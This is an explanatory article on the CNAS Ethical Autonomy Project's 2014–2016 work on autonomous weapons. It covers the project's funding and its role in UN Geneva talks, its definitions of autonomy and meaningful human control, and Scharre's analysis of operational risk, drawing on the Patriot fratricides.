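# The CNAS Ethical Autonomy Project on autonomous weapons and stability

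## What was the Ethical Autonomy Project, and what did it do?

The Ethical Autonomy Project was a research project on autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works on US defence and foreign policy. CNAS announced it in October 2014 and published its main papers between then and April 2016. The project defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, is meant to select and attack targets no human has specifically chosen. Its researchers wrote a handful of short papers, several timed for United Nations meetings in Geneva, and a longer report on what could happen if such weapons failed. Their main contributions were a set of definitions and the argument that an autonomous weapon could be dangerous even if it was lawful.

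### The debate it joined

The public argument over these weapons intensified in November 2012. On the 19th, Human Rights Watch called for a ban on "killer robots" before it was too late. On the 21st, the US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. American diplomats later told other governments that the directive aims to "ensure appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Scharre and Horowitz (2015) pointed out in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that few other states had any guidelines. Meanwhile, non-governmental organisations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to press for a ban, and by October 2014 it had 53 member groups.

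Governments took the matter to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members restrict or ban particular weapons through separate protocols. They banned blinding lasers this way in 1995. The members decide by consensus, so one objector can hold up a decision. *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2014) describes their meeting of 13–16 May 2014 as the first multilateral one on fully autonomous weapons. Mary Wareham, of Human Rights Watch, coordinated the Campaign and reported on the Geneva meetings in detail, from a ban supporter's point of view.

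Much of the discussion in Geneva concerned the laws of war, which apply to every weapon. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and the rule on precautions requires commanders to take steps to limit civilian casualties. Delegates disagreed over whether these rules are enough for a machine that picks its own targets or whether states need a new one.

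The UN programme, *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2014), already lists Scharre as a speaker for CNAS on the first afternoon, on whether existing systems showed a trend towards greater autonomy. Matthew Waxman, a law professor at Columbia University and former Pentagon official, spoke on one of the legal panels the next day. The choice of legal speakers annoyed Human Rights Watch. In its *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2014), its researcher Bonnie Docherty told the meeting that other legal experts held different views from the panel's, and that new law was the best answer.

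### Founding, people and money

CNAS (2014) announced the project in a press release dated 28 October, although Waxman had written about it on the 26th as the previous week's news. The three co-directors were Scharre, who ran the think tank's 20YY Warfare Initiative; Ben FitzGerald, who ran its Technology and National Security Program; and Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania with a part-time post at CNAS. They wanted to help "states, activists, academics and militaries" with the problems of autonomy in future weapons, and promised to act as a clearing house for research from all sides and hold public events. Unlike campaigners for a ban, CNAS described the task as balancing ethics and strategic stability against "technological opportunities and future warfighting needs". The release misdates the first CCW talks to May 2013, but the project's later papers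 give the correct date, May 2014.

Before joining CNAS, Scharre led the Pentagon working group that drafted Directive 3000.09. Waxman (2014) mentioned this in *New CNAS Program on Autonomous Weapons*, where he advised readers to watch the project closely because CNAS had such strong links to the Defense Department through its leaders and fellows. Presumably he meant that ideas developed at CNAS were more likely than most to reach policy. Waxman was a sympathetic observer, having co-written a paper arguing that a ban would not work but the laws of war could.

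A critic could instead question Scharre's neutrality, since he was now assessing, as an independent expert, a field in which he had helped to write the leading government policy. The project's papers call the United States a "notable exception" among states for having guidelines at all. The author notes on its two briefs for UN delegates list Scharre's positions at CNAS but not his part in the directive. The project's other parent, the 20YY initiative, was not neutral either. It had opened in January 2014 with a report urging the United States to prepare for a kind of war in which, as CNAS (2014) summarised it, "unmanned and autonomous systems will play central war-fighting roles".

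A charity, the MacArthur Foundation, funded the project. Its grant list, *Center for a New American Security*, shows $100,000 over two years, starting in 2014, for work on what autonomous weapons are, why states might develop them and how states might regulate them. But CNAS as a whole took more than $7 million from defence contractors between 2014 and 2019, including nearly $2.4 million from Northrop Grumman, according to Responsible Statecraft's *New report shows more than $1B from war industry and govt* (2020). Responsible Statecraft's *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS* (2021) reported that this was the most contractor money received by any of fifty leading American think tanks. Both articles come from the magazine of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained US foreign policy, but the totals rest on donors' names that CNAS publishes.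 Contractors were still giving in the year to September 2024, for which CNAS lists Northrop Grumman and a Pentagon agency among donors of $500,000 or more. Lockheed Martin, RTX and Boeing each gave between $100,000 and $249,999, and Anduril, which makes military drones, gave at least $50,000.

CNAS answers criticism of its funding by saying that it takes no institutional positions, and its funding rules reserve full control over content for CNAS, whoever the donor is. The critics' best examples concern other work, such as a CNAS paper that recommended buying more B-21 bombers without mentioning that Northrop Grumman, which builds them, was a major donor. The Ethical Autonomy papers name their funder, and it would be odd for an arms maker to fund a warning that autonomous weapons might fail catastrophically. However, the project's definitions leave most weapons already on sale outside the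 troubling category, which a suspicious reader may find convenient for arms makers. I would judge the definitions on their merits rather than by who the donors are.

### The publications

The project first published a two-page brief in November 2014, for delegates about to decide whether the CCW should go on discussing autonomous weapons. Scharre and Horowitz's working paper on autonomy followed on 13 February 2015. It explained what autonomy is and how existing weapons use it, and counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can fire on their own under human supervision. *Popular Science*, in *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think*, welcomed the paper as a source of shared vocabulary but noted that it did not offer all the answers on how militaries should treat such machines. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), published in March,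 discussed a phrase that campaigners had coined but nobody had precisely defined. A four-page primer for UN delegates appeared on 7 April.

After that, the project published less often. Scharre published its longest study, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, in February 2016. *Autonomous Weapons and Human Control* (Scharre and Sayler, 2016), published on 7 April, is a short illustrated account of how future weapons would differ from present ones. Kelley Sayler, a CNAS researcher, had also worked on both UN briefs.

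According to the working papers of February and March 2015, the series would "culminate in a final report in late 2015". No such report seems to have appeared. The project's web page at CNAS lists nothing described as a final report, and puts the February 2016 study at the top of its highlights. That study probably took the final report's place. If so, it was a couple of months late and much narrower than planned. It had one author and dealt with risk, while the plan had also covered legal, moral, ethical and policy questions.

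### In Geneva

The project first advised governments to continue their talks on autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations* (Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler, 2014) urged CCW members to renew the mandate for another round in 2015, examine technical questions in more depth and clarify the terminology. The members did renew the mandate, for up to five days of talks in April 2015. The brief should not be credited with the renewal, because it came out in the week of the decision and most of the states that had spoken publicly on the subject since 2013 had done so to support talks.

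Before the next meeting, in April 2015, CNAS held workshops in Washington on meaningful human control (December 2014) and ethical autonomy (February 2015), which campaigners attended (Wareham, 2015, *Report on Activities*). The German chair then invited Scharre and Horowitz to be among the April meeting's thirty outside speakers. Scharre sat on the opening technical panel beside the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called for early action on autonomous weapons. Horowitz spoke on international security. CNAS also spoke on its own behalf in the general debate, the session on the weapons' characteristics and the closing discussion, according to *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts*, a speaker list compiled by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

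*Autonomous Weapons at the UN* (Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler, 2015), a primer that delegates could read beforehand, goes through the disputed points as a series of questions. When they addressed whether the weapons would violate human dignity, Scharre and his colleagues argued that the laws of war give combatants no "right to a dignified death" and that armies had never customarily granted one. They argued both ways on morality, writing that machines might spare people whom frightened or vengeful soldiers would kill, and might also kill people whom a soldier could lawfully shoot but would choose to let live. They ended with their one specific proposal, that states, whose discussions so far had focused on the conduct of war, should next examine strategic stability (whether such weapons make crises between rivals more dangerous), "perhaps in the form of a working group".

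States did not take this up. In the closing session, Austria wanted a formal expert group to work on legal questions and human control, the United States wanted an agreed document on how governments review new weapons, and Germany wanted transparency measures. In November 2015 the members agreed to hold a third general meeting of experts, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots*. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, reproduces the meeting's mandate, which covers "questions related to emerging technologies" in this area and does not mention stability.

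There is also little sign that the project's attempt to define human control helped delegates in 2015. They discussed the phrase a month after the March paper came out. France called it too vague, India said its doubts had deepened, and Pakistan was "equally confused". None of the eleven states in Wareham's account of that session took up CNAS's definition. A group of scientists who favour a ban asked about the method behind a survey Horowitz had presented in his talk, and Russia and Sierra Leone also commented on it.

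Among government positions, the American one was closest to that of CNAS. CNAS speakers stressed sound design, testing and operator training, and US diplomats also spoke of testing weapons so that they behave as intended. But the diplomats were citing Directive 3000.09, and Scharre had led its drafting before the project began. That common origin explains the resemblance better than anything delegates read in 2015. Others at the same meeting also raised concerns about stability. China worried about the strategic balance, Britain asked about arms races, and the scientists' group warned that complex systems might interact in unexpected ways and start attacks too fast for people to stop.

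The evidence, then, shows only that these researchers had access. The organisers wanted them present, and campaigners thought their workshops worth attending. That access could have shaped how individual diplomats thought without leaving a trace in the statements, but claiming access is weaker than claiming influence on what states decided.

Attendance at the talks kept growing, from 87 states in 2014 to 94 in April 2016 (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2016), and later that year the members agreed to set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. Scharre addressed it on 15 November 2017. A month earlier, the company DeepMind had unveiled a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and then beat the 2016 version, which had learned from human games, by 100 games to nil. In *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts* (Scharre, 2017), he argued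 that with technology moving so fast, states should begin with people: "The technology changes, but the human stays the same." They should ask which decisions in war they would still want a person to make if they had every machine they could imagine. He cared less about whether they called human control meaningful, appropriate or necessary than about their reasons for choosing the word. This was a looser position than the project's in 2015, when it warned that an undefined phrase could lead to bad policy. He did not repeat the call for a working group.

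### How it ended

CNAS does not appear to have announced the project's end. In January 2016, the press note *Autonomous Weapons Fears and the Davos World Economic Forum* (Scharre, 2016) still described Scharre as the project's director. The MacArthur grant was due to run out that year, and the foundation's later grants to CNAS went to other subjects, chiefly nuclear proliferation and North Korea. By August 2017, CNAS was advertising a "new research initiative" and a forthcoming book by Scharre, *Army of None* (CNAS, 2017).

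From then on the work continued as research on artificial intelligence, with other funders. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation concerned with risks from advanced AI, recommended $116,744 for Scharre's projects on AI and security. It recommended a further $101,187 for an international working group on what it called "confidence-building measures", steps that rival states take to avoid miscalculation. The work returned to stability in 2021, when the Carnegie Corporation of New York (2021) paid for unofficial talks between experts from nuclear-armed states. The experts were to draft agreements on keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches and on stopping incidents between autonomous systems from escalating. This was close to what the 2015 primer had proposed for the CCW, except that governments did not take part.

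Scharre later became executive vice president of CNAS, and Horowitz went to the Pentagon to direct an office for policy on emerging capabilities. In March 2025 the think tank's defence programme started another initiative on AI and autonomy in war. The first question listed in CNAS (2025) was how the United States and its allies could use these technologies.

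## What did it count as an autonomous weapon, and as meaningful human control?

When the project began, neither states nor the campaigners for a ban had agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. In an interview quoted in CNAS's *Before Anyone Bans Killer Robots, We Have to Define What They Are* (2015), Scharre complained that the campaigners had "leapt to conclusions" about weapons nobody could identify. He and Horowitz offered a definition in their February 2015 working paper. A month later they tried to define "meaningful human control", the standard that campaigners wanted every weapon to meet.

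### Three kinds of autonomy

Scharre and Horowitz defined autonomy as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. Writers on robots often rank machines by their "level" of autonomy, but the rankings rarely match, and Scharre and Horowitz thought this was because the word covers three separate things. The first is the relationship between the person and the machine: whether the machine waits for a human, runs while a human watches, or runs with nobody able to step in. The second is the machine's complexity, which ranges from a tripwire through rule-based software to a system that learns. The third is the task the machine performs. Each can change without the others. For example, a landmine and a toaster both work alone once someone has set them, and both rely on a simple mechanical switch, but their tasks are very different.

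People in the field describe a human's role in operating a machine in terms of a loop. A human is "in the loop" if the machine must wait for them before continuing, "on the loop" if it acts alone while they watch and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if they cannot intervene. Scharre and Horowitz applied these terms only to the task of choosing and attacking specific targets, and much of the later argument stems from that choice. Under their scheme, a pilot who picks a target and fires a missile at it is in the loop, even if nobody can control or recall the missile after launch.

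### The definitions and the survey

The authors defined an autonomous weapon as one that "is intended to select and engage targets" that no human has specifically chosen. (To engage is to attack.) A human-supervised autonomous weapon does the same, but its operators can monitor and halt it. A semi-autonomous weapon automates some part of targeting but is meant to attack only "individual targets or specific groups" that a human has chosen. The authors suggested "self-targeted" and "human-targeted" as names that might cause less confusion.

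Nearly all guided weapons fall into the semi-autonomous class. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres and then used two underwater microphones to steer towards the noise of a ship's propeller. The crew that fired it had already found a ship and aimed at it, so the microphones only corrected their aim. Scharre and Horowitz also count an air-to-air missile that finds its target after launch as semi-autonomous, even if the pilot has detected the enemy aircraft only by radar. Pilots time and direct the shot so that only the target is in view when the missile's guidance sensor switches on.

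The CNAS survey found at least 30 countries that had or were developing human-supervised weapons, such as the American Aegis and Patriot air defences and the Russian Arena, which protects vehicles from incoming rockets. These weapons defended ships, vehicles and bases with people in them, and they fired at objects rather than people. Their crews were close enough to switch them off by hand. One possible exception was a South Korean sentry gun, because sources conflicted over whether it could fire at people without a human's permission.

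Scharre and Horowitz found only two weapons in service that chose targets with nobody able to intervene. One was the PMK-2, a sea mine used by Russia and China that releases a torpedo when a ship passes. The other was the Israeli Harpy, the only operational loitering munition they could find, which Israel had sold to Turkey, South Korea, India and China.

### HARM and Harpy

The Harpy and the American HARM missile both attack radars. The HARM has a maximum range of 90 km and a top speed of over 1,200 km/h, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. A crew who fired one without knowing of a radar would probably waste it. The Harpy can fly 500 km at 185 km/h, which takes 2.7 hours, or 36 times as long. Even if the search area is 100 km from the launcher, the Harpy has more than two hours left to search it. Its crew need only expect that a radar of the right type will be transmitting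 somewhere in the area.

A loitering munition's radar-recognising sensor and software may be no more sophisticated than a homing missile's, but the crews make different decisions. The crew firing a HARM, a homing missile, choose a particular radar, while the crew launching a Harpy, a loitering munition, choose a type of object and a place to look for it. The HARM's flight is too short for it to search for a target, so its crew must choose one before launch.

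Other experts classified the Harpy differently. The researcher Heather Roff, in Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous or "Semi" Autonomous Weapons?* (2015), listed it among weapons still considered semi-autonomous, because a human had selected hostile radars in advance. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists similarly classed any weapon that scans for a preset radar signature as automatic. The disagreement is over whether choosing a type of target counts as choosing a target. Scharre and Horowitz rightly ruled this out with the word "specific", because otherwise a weapon sent to destroy any tank it could find in a whole province would also be semi-autonomous.

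### The dispute over intention

The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 defined autonomous weapons by what they can do, but semi-autonomous weapons by what they are intended to do. An autonomous weapon was one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage" targets or groups that an operator has selected. A missile that finds its target after launch arguably fits both definitions, although the directive expressly lists it as semi-autonomous. Scharre and Horowitz removed the overlap by changing "can" to "is intended to", so that both definitions depend on intent. They also loosened the directive's definition of a supervised weapon by requiring only that operators be able to halt it, rather than be able to stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

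A drawback of the change is that nobody can tell the class of some weapons by inspecting them. A weapon that can hunt for its own targets now counts as semi-autonomous if its owners intend to use it only against targets they have chosen. Scharre had already given an example on the legal website Just Security in 2014. In the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship Tomahawk missile that searched for Soviet ships over the horizon. If the navy had had a good way to give the missile the ships' locations, he wrote, "it would have been a homing missile". Better information would thus have moved the same missile from one class to the other. This is consistent, because a crew that knows where the ship is makes a different decision.

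The label mattered because the 2012 directive required three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, but exempted semi-autonomous weapons. The physicist Mark Gubrud (2015), who wanted a ban, thought the exemption let through the weapons at the frontier of the arms race. His main example was the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which the Pentagon classed as semi-autonomous. Markoff (2014) reported in *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* that a bomber launched one in a test off California in 2013. The crew directed the missile for half the journey, and then it broke contact, picked one of three ships without human oversight and hit it.

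Gubrud had already argued with Scharre and Horowitz about this, and he thought their new wording clarified very little. He asked whether a human must specify a target by name, type, location or behaviour. If a name is enough, he wrote, then even the Terminator, the film robot sent to kill a particular woman, might qualify as semi-autonomous. The criticism is fair, because Scharre and Horowitz accepted that a weapon could gain better sensors and change its own route and still count as semi-autonomous, and they set no limit on how long or how far it might search for a target a human had named.

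They also refused to apply the word "decision" to anything a machine does, to avoid questions about free will. Gubrud replied that a missile approaching an unknown ship has to make a decision. Its computers score how closely the radar and infrared signals match a stored profile, and it attacks if the score passes a threshold. The designers cannot require certainty, or the missile would never hit anything. A human may have chosen the target ship, but the missile still has to judge whether the ship it is approaching is that target.

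Gubrud called a weapon autonomous whenever it operates without further human intervention. If it then does what its owners wanted, he wrote, that "just means it hasn't malfunctioned (yet)." Crootof's law review article *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015) also defined autonomous weapons by their capability and concluded that they already existed.

Scharre and Horowitz argued that if a seeker makes a weapon autonomous, then such weapons have existed for some seventy years and "this entire discussion is a lot of fuss for nothing". They added that rules that broad could also ban precision weapons that have reduced civilian casualties. Gubrud countered that the fuss was about the future, and that a treaty could list exceptions, for example for defences against incoming missiles. His argument was stronger, because autonomous weapons could have existed for decades and still be about to become dangerous.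 Scharre and Horowitz also had to allow for existing weapons, since by their own definition about 30 countries had autonomous weapons or were developing them. They had also started from the premise that autonomous weapons, however defined, "generally do not exist today", which was part of what their critics disputed.

Gubrud was closer to Scharre and Horowitz on the Harpy than these differences suggest. He wanted no autonomous system ever to seek generic classes of target, and they call the Harpy autonomous because it seeks a class of target. The two sides disagreed mainly about missiles that search for a target a person has already chosen.

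Campaigners were not consistent about missiles either. The Local's *Norway's 'killer robot' technology under fire* (2014) reported that in October 2014 Alexander Harang, a Norwegian member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, called for a debate on Norway's new Joint Strike Missile before its development was complete. The next month, Scharre and Horowitz asked in *Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014) whether homing torpedoes, which nearly every modern military uses, were killer robots too. Their working paper notes that activists call some existing weapons "precursors" of the ones they fear, citing a statement on missile systems that the Campaign issued that November. Yet when a critic pointed out that the usual "select and engage" definition covers the Patriot, Wareham told the interviewer in Inverse's *Does the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Ignore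 Killer Robots?* that Patriot was "absolutely not" within the proposed ban. The Campaign, too, wanted a definition that excluded such defences.

American diplomats defined autonomous weapons more narrowly than CNAS did. Human Rights Watch's *Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* (2017) quotes their position of November 2015, that lethal autonomous weapons "do not exist" and that the term excludes defensive systems. CNAS had counted both the defensive systems and the Harpy as existing autonomous weapons. Later research supports treating loitering weapons like the Harpy as unusual. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that they were the only offensive weapons known to find and attack targets autonomously. The institute found 49 deployed systems, including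 defensive ones, that could do this without human intervention, according to The Economist (2019).

### Drones that finish the attack themselves

Some attack drones now used in Ukraine are a harder case for the definition. The operator flies the drone by video and marks a vehicle on the screen, and software then steers the last stretch, so jamming the radio link no longer protects the target. By the project's definition this drone is semi-autonomous, because a human has chosen the individual vehicle and the software keeps the weapon on target, much as the Wren's microphones did. If the software loses the vehicle in smoke and locks on to a different one, the drone has failed, but it still counts as semi-autonomous because nobody intended the switch. Gubrud would call it autonomous from the moment the operator handed over the steering.

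If the operator instead marks an area and sets the drone to attack any armoured vehicle it finds there, the drone becomes a small Harpy, though its airframe, camera and most of its software could be the same. A HARM's short flight gives outsiders some reason to believe that its crew know their target, but they have no such reason with a drone that can circle and look around. Roff warned that militaries would only need to claim that a weapon was semi-autonomous, and her warning is serious for drones like these. An honest commander can still use the project's definition to see what kind of decision they are making, but an inspector from another country would have almost nothing to check.

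Battlefield reports can be just as hard to classify. Hearne (2025) writes in *Terminators* that the first known use of killer robots to hunt people was in Libya in March 2020, when government forces used Turkish Kargu-2 drones. Hearne quotes a UN report that the drones could attack "without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, but so can any missile that its crew cannot recall. Whether the drones were acting as autonomous weapons in the project's sense depends on whether an operator had picked the targets beforehand, which the quoted words don't specify.

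### What control was supposed to achieve

A weapon called autonomous may still be under human control. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on British policy, and it spread quickly. Human Rights Watch (2015) found the idea in nearly two-thirds of government statements on the first day of the April 2015 talks in Geneva.

In their March 2015 primer, Horowitz and Scharre identified two views of the purpose of meaningful human control. Some people saw it as a way of designing and using weapons so that soldiers can obey the existing laws of war. Others, whom the primer called maximalists, wanted it to be a separate legal principle alongside distinction and proportionality. Under the maximalist view, a weapon that could comply with every existing rule would still be illegal without meaningful human control. Some thought the principle had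 always been implicit in the law. In *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014*, a talk on behalf of Article 36, Boillot (2014) agreed that it was implicit but pointed out that no rule explicitly required it.

Horowitz and Scharre took neither side. They drew on what others had written to identify three problems that existing law might leave unsolved. The first was accountability, since a weapon might malfunction and hit the wrong target with no human responsible for the choice. The second was moral responsibility. Weighing civilian deaths against military advantage is a moral judgement, and some people think a human should make it even if a machine could do so lawfully. The third was controllability, because a weapon that is legal when it works might still do great harm when it fails.

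They then looked at how people control weapons already in use, and proposed three components of meaningful control: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful; and the weapon is designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that control is effective. The table compares these with the requirements of Article 36 and of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and scholars who favour a ban.

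| | Horowitz and Scharre | Article 36, 2013 | Robot arms control committee, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Enough about the target, weapon and context to ensure that the action is lawful | Adequate information on the target area, the reason for the proposed target, the mission and the weapon's effects | Full awareness of the target area, and the ability to react to changes since planning |
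| Decision | An informed, conscious decision to use the weapon | A positive human action to start the attack | Active thought about the attack, with time to deliberate |
| After launch | No ability to recall the weapon required | No separate requirement | A means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack |
| Further conditions | Sound design, testing and training | Accountability for those who assess the information and carry out the attack | None |

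Nobody in this debate thought that pressing a button was enough for meaningful human control. Horowitz and Scharre borrowed an example from earlier writers, in which a person sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on, without knowing anything about the target or the consequences. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range also depends on information from machines, but weighs it before firing.

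They rejected the committee's standard, arguing that warfare has never met it. Soldiers have fired without a full view of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and they could not recall a stone after launch. This is enough to reject the word "full" and a recall requirement for every weapon, but the argument is weaker for autonomous weapons. A catapult stone lands roughly where someone aimed it, while a Harpy's target depends on which radars transmit during the two hours or more after launch, so changes during that time matter far more. The committee could stop applying its standard to ordinary projectiles and still apply it to weapons that search for targets.

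### Could a Harpy launch pass?

A Harpy launch could satisfy the primer's three components of meaningful human control. If a commander sends a well-tested Harpy, with a crew trained to use it, over empty desert where reliable intelligence shows only enemy air-defence radars, the commander has made an informed decision. Under the primer's wording, that decision concerns "the use of weapons" and need not concern each target. The same launch over a city would probably not qualify, because the commander could not know what would be near a radar two hours later. Roff added that a military object is not always a lawful target, since attacking it must also bring a military advantage, and she saw nothing in existing weapons that took this into account. The Harpy's commander therefore has to judge in advance whether attacking each radar the weapon might find would bring such an advantage.

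So a weapon can be autonomous and still be under meaningful human control as the primer defines it. Horowitz and Scharre clearly accepted this for supervised defences, which they counted as controlled although nobody approves each shot. Many campaigners could not accept it. As Human Rights Watch (2018) put it, the Campaign's position at the April 2018 talks was that requiring meaningful control and banning autonomous weapons are "two sides of the same coin". But if the desert launch counts as being under meaningful human control, requiring such control would not ban every autonomous weapon.

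The primer leaves open the level at which a human must exercise control, which makes its test much weaker. If a senior commander need only set the rules for using force, one informed order could cover a hundred Harpys for a week. If a human must approve every target, even a single Harpy fails the test, and so do the defences that the authors wanted to keep. Article 36 chose the individual attack, which might include several targets, and its *Need for meaningful human control over weapons highlighted by AI experts* called for "deliberative moral reasoning by human beings" each time. That is a workable middle course, but it shifts the argument to how long a single attack can last and how wide an area it can cover. Horowitz and Scharre asked whether control should apply to individual attacks but did not answer. Without an answer, two governments could both adopt the three components and still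 disagree about every contested weapon.

The components were also less neutral between the two views than the authors hoped. Under them, the operator needs only enough information to make the action lawful. That suits people who see control as a means of obeying existing law, but it offers little to a maximalist. The authors expected accountability to follow from informed decisions, but a commander who knew enough at launch may not be to blame if the weapon malfunctions. They conceded that this problem needed more work.

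People still use the phrase "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it means. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022) recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people. For those that target objects such as vehicles, it recommends meaningful human control and compliance with existing law, but not necessarily a ban. The Campaign could therefore accept a Harpy, which attacks radars, under those conditions, and its position is now nearer to the primer's than it was in 2018. Horowitz still thinks existing law is the place to start. When the interviewer in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* asked about drones with "last-mile capability", he replied that the law already requires human responsibility for the use of force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow, a radar-guided missile or an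 autonomous weapon.

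## Why did it expect accidents and unintended escalation?

The March 2015 primer listed controllability as one of several problems, and Scharre (2016) devoted *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* to it. He assumed that an autonomous weapon works under most conditions and that a commander can use it lawfully in at least some places, such as under the sea, where there are no civilians. He then asked how its failures would differ from those of a similar weapon with a human in the loop. Because of these assumptions, his argument is relevant even to people who think the legal objections to these weapons are exaggerated.

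### How much damage a failure can do

Scharre counted as a failure any behaviour the operators did not intend, whether it came from a software bug, a broken part, hacking or a situation the designers had not foreseen. Risk depends on the probability of a failure and its consequences, and his main claim is about the consequences. He used "damage potential" for the harm a failing system could do before a human can correct it. Damage potential depends on how hazardous the task is (a 2,000-pound bomb is worse than a taser), how long it takes before someone can step in, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

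He gave no formula for combining these factors, but a failing weapon keeps making mistaken attacks at some rate until a human stops it or it runs out of ammunition, and its reach determines what it can hit in the meantime. A supervisor can do little to limit the damage if the weapon can fire all its ammunition before they notice the failure.

To show the effect of autonomy alone, Scharre compared four radar-hunting weapons that could all use the same sensor and software. Two exist and two are hypothetical drones.

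| Weapon | What the human decides | What happens if it mistakes other objects for enemy radars |
|---|---|---|
| HARM homing missile | To attack a particular radar | It can hit one wrong object, which must be in the sensor's view during a short flight |
| Semi-autonomous drone | Whether to attack each target the drone reports | The human can refuse the target, or stop after one bad strike |
| Harpy loitering munition | To attack a radar somewhere in an area | It can hit one wrong object anywhere in that area, and the crew may be unable to recall it |
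| Fully autonomous drone | To send the drone hunting in an area | It can hit one wrong object after another until its missiles run out, over thousands of miles |

The two drones could carry the same missiles and fly equally far, so the difference in damage comes entirely from the human who can refuse the second shot. If fifty autonomous drones with four missiles each shared a flaw, they could make up to 200 wrong attacks. Scharre thought such mass failures were much less likely with people, because thousands of soldiers will hardly ever make the same mistake at the same time. That is true of most mistakes, but soldiers with the same training can share a bad habit, as his main military example shows.

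### The Patriot shootdowns

Scharre took his account of accidents from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued that in a complex system whose parts affect one another quickly, small faults will eventually combine in a way nobody predicted. He called the result a normal accident. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Within 13 seconds, a leaking seal had shut off the cooling pumps, the emergency cooling had failed because someone had left a valve closed, and a second valve had stuck open. The operators took two hours and twenty minutes to discover the stuck valve because its indicator light had also failed.

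The American Patriot air-defence system had two such accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. The software had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile, and the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft did not correct the error. The battery was in a semi-autonomous mode, so a human had to approve the shot, and did. Army investigators later criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question".

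On 2 April another Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 fighter and killed the pilot. The batteries had been on standby since the first accident. A false track of an incoming ballistic missile then appeared, probably because of electromagnetic interference, and the operators brought their battery to "ready". They did not know, or had forgotten, that it was in auto-fire mode, so switching to "ready" had the same effect as ordering it to fire. Investigators never established why the missile hit the fighter.

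These two shootdowns of friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the Patriots shot down a friendly aircraft only about once in every 20,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, estimated that there were millions of possible encounters between the 60 Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft.

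Scharre used the board's figure to show how a good test result can mislead. A weapon that wrongly attacked a friendly aircraft in one of every 10,000 encounters would cause the loss of 100 aircraft over one million encounters, even though most people would consider it fairly safe. Several million encounters would lead to the "hundreds" of losses he warned of.

The weapon in this example is hypothetical. The real Patriot was fifty times safer, with two shootdowns in a million encounters, or one in 500,000. The calculation also assumes that the weapon stays in use at the same error rate, but its owners would surely stop using it long before the hundredth loss. Even a fully autonomous weapon eventually lands or runs out of ammunition, so an army would lose a hundred aircraft only if it missed the pattern for a long time or the flaw affected many weapons at once.

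Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable rests partly on arithmetic. If each encounter has an independent chance p of failure, the chance of at least one failure in n encounters is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in 10,000, that chance is 63 per cent after 10,000 encounters and over 99 per cent after 50,000. Testing can reduce p, but Perrow thought nobody could bring it to zero in such systems or know in advance how low it was. NASA's experience supports the second point. Before the Challenger disaster, its engineers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. The fleet lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

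The US Navy's submarines are the best evidence against this pessimism. The navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then began a strict safety programme, and by 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under that programme. Scharre doubted that every service and country with autonomous weapons could match this, and he was probably right. But the navy's record shows that a well-run system can avoid a theoretically inevitable accident for decades, which may be longer than a particular weapon stays in service.

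In war, an enemy will also try to make autonomous weapons fail, a danger that reactors and shuttles do not face. Scharre listed hacking, false signals and "behavioral hacking", which means learning how a system reacts and exploiting those reactions.

### A human between one attack and the next

Scharre's remedy was to keep a human in the loop as a fail-safe who can stop the weapon when it goes wrong. He distinguished this job from two others that people do in an attack, operating the weapon and judging whether the attack is right. An American aircrew did all three jobs over Serbia in April 1999. The weapons officer was steering a missile by its infrared camera towards a suspected radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, he sent the missile into an empty field.

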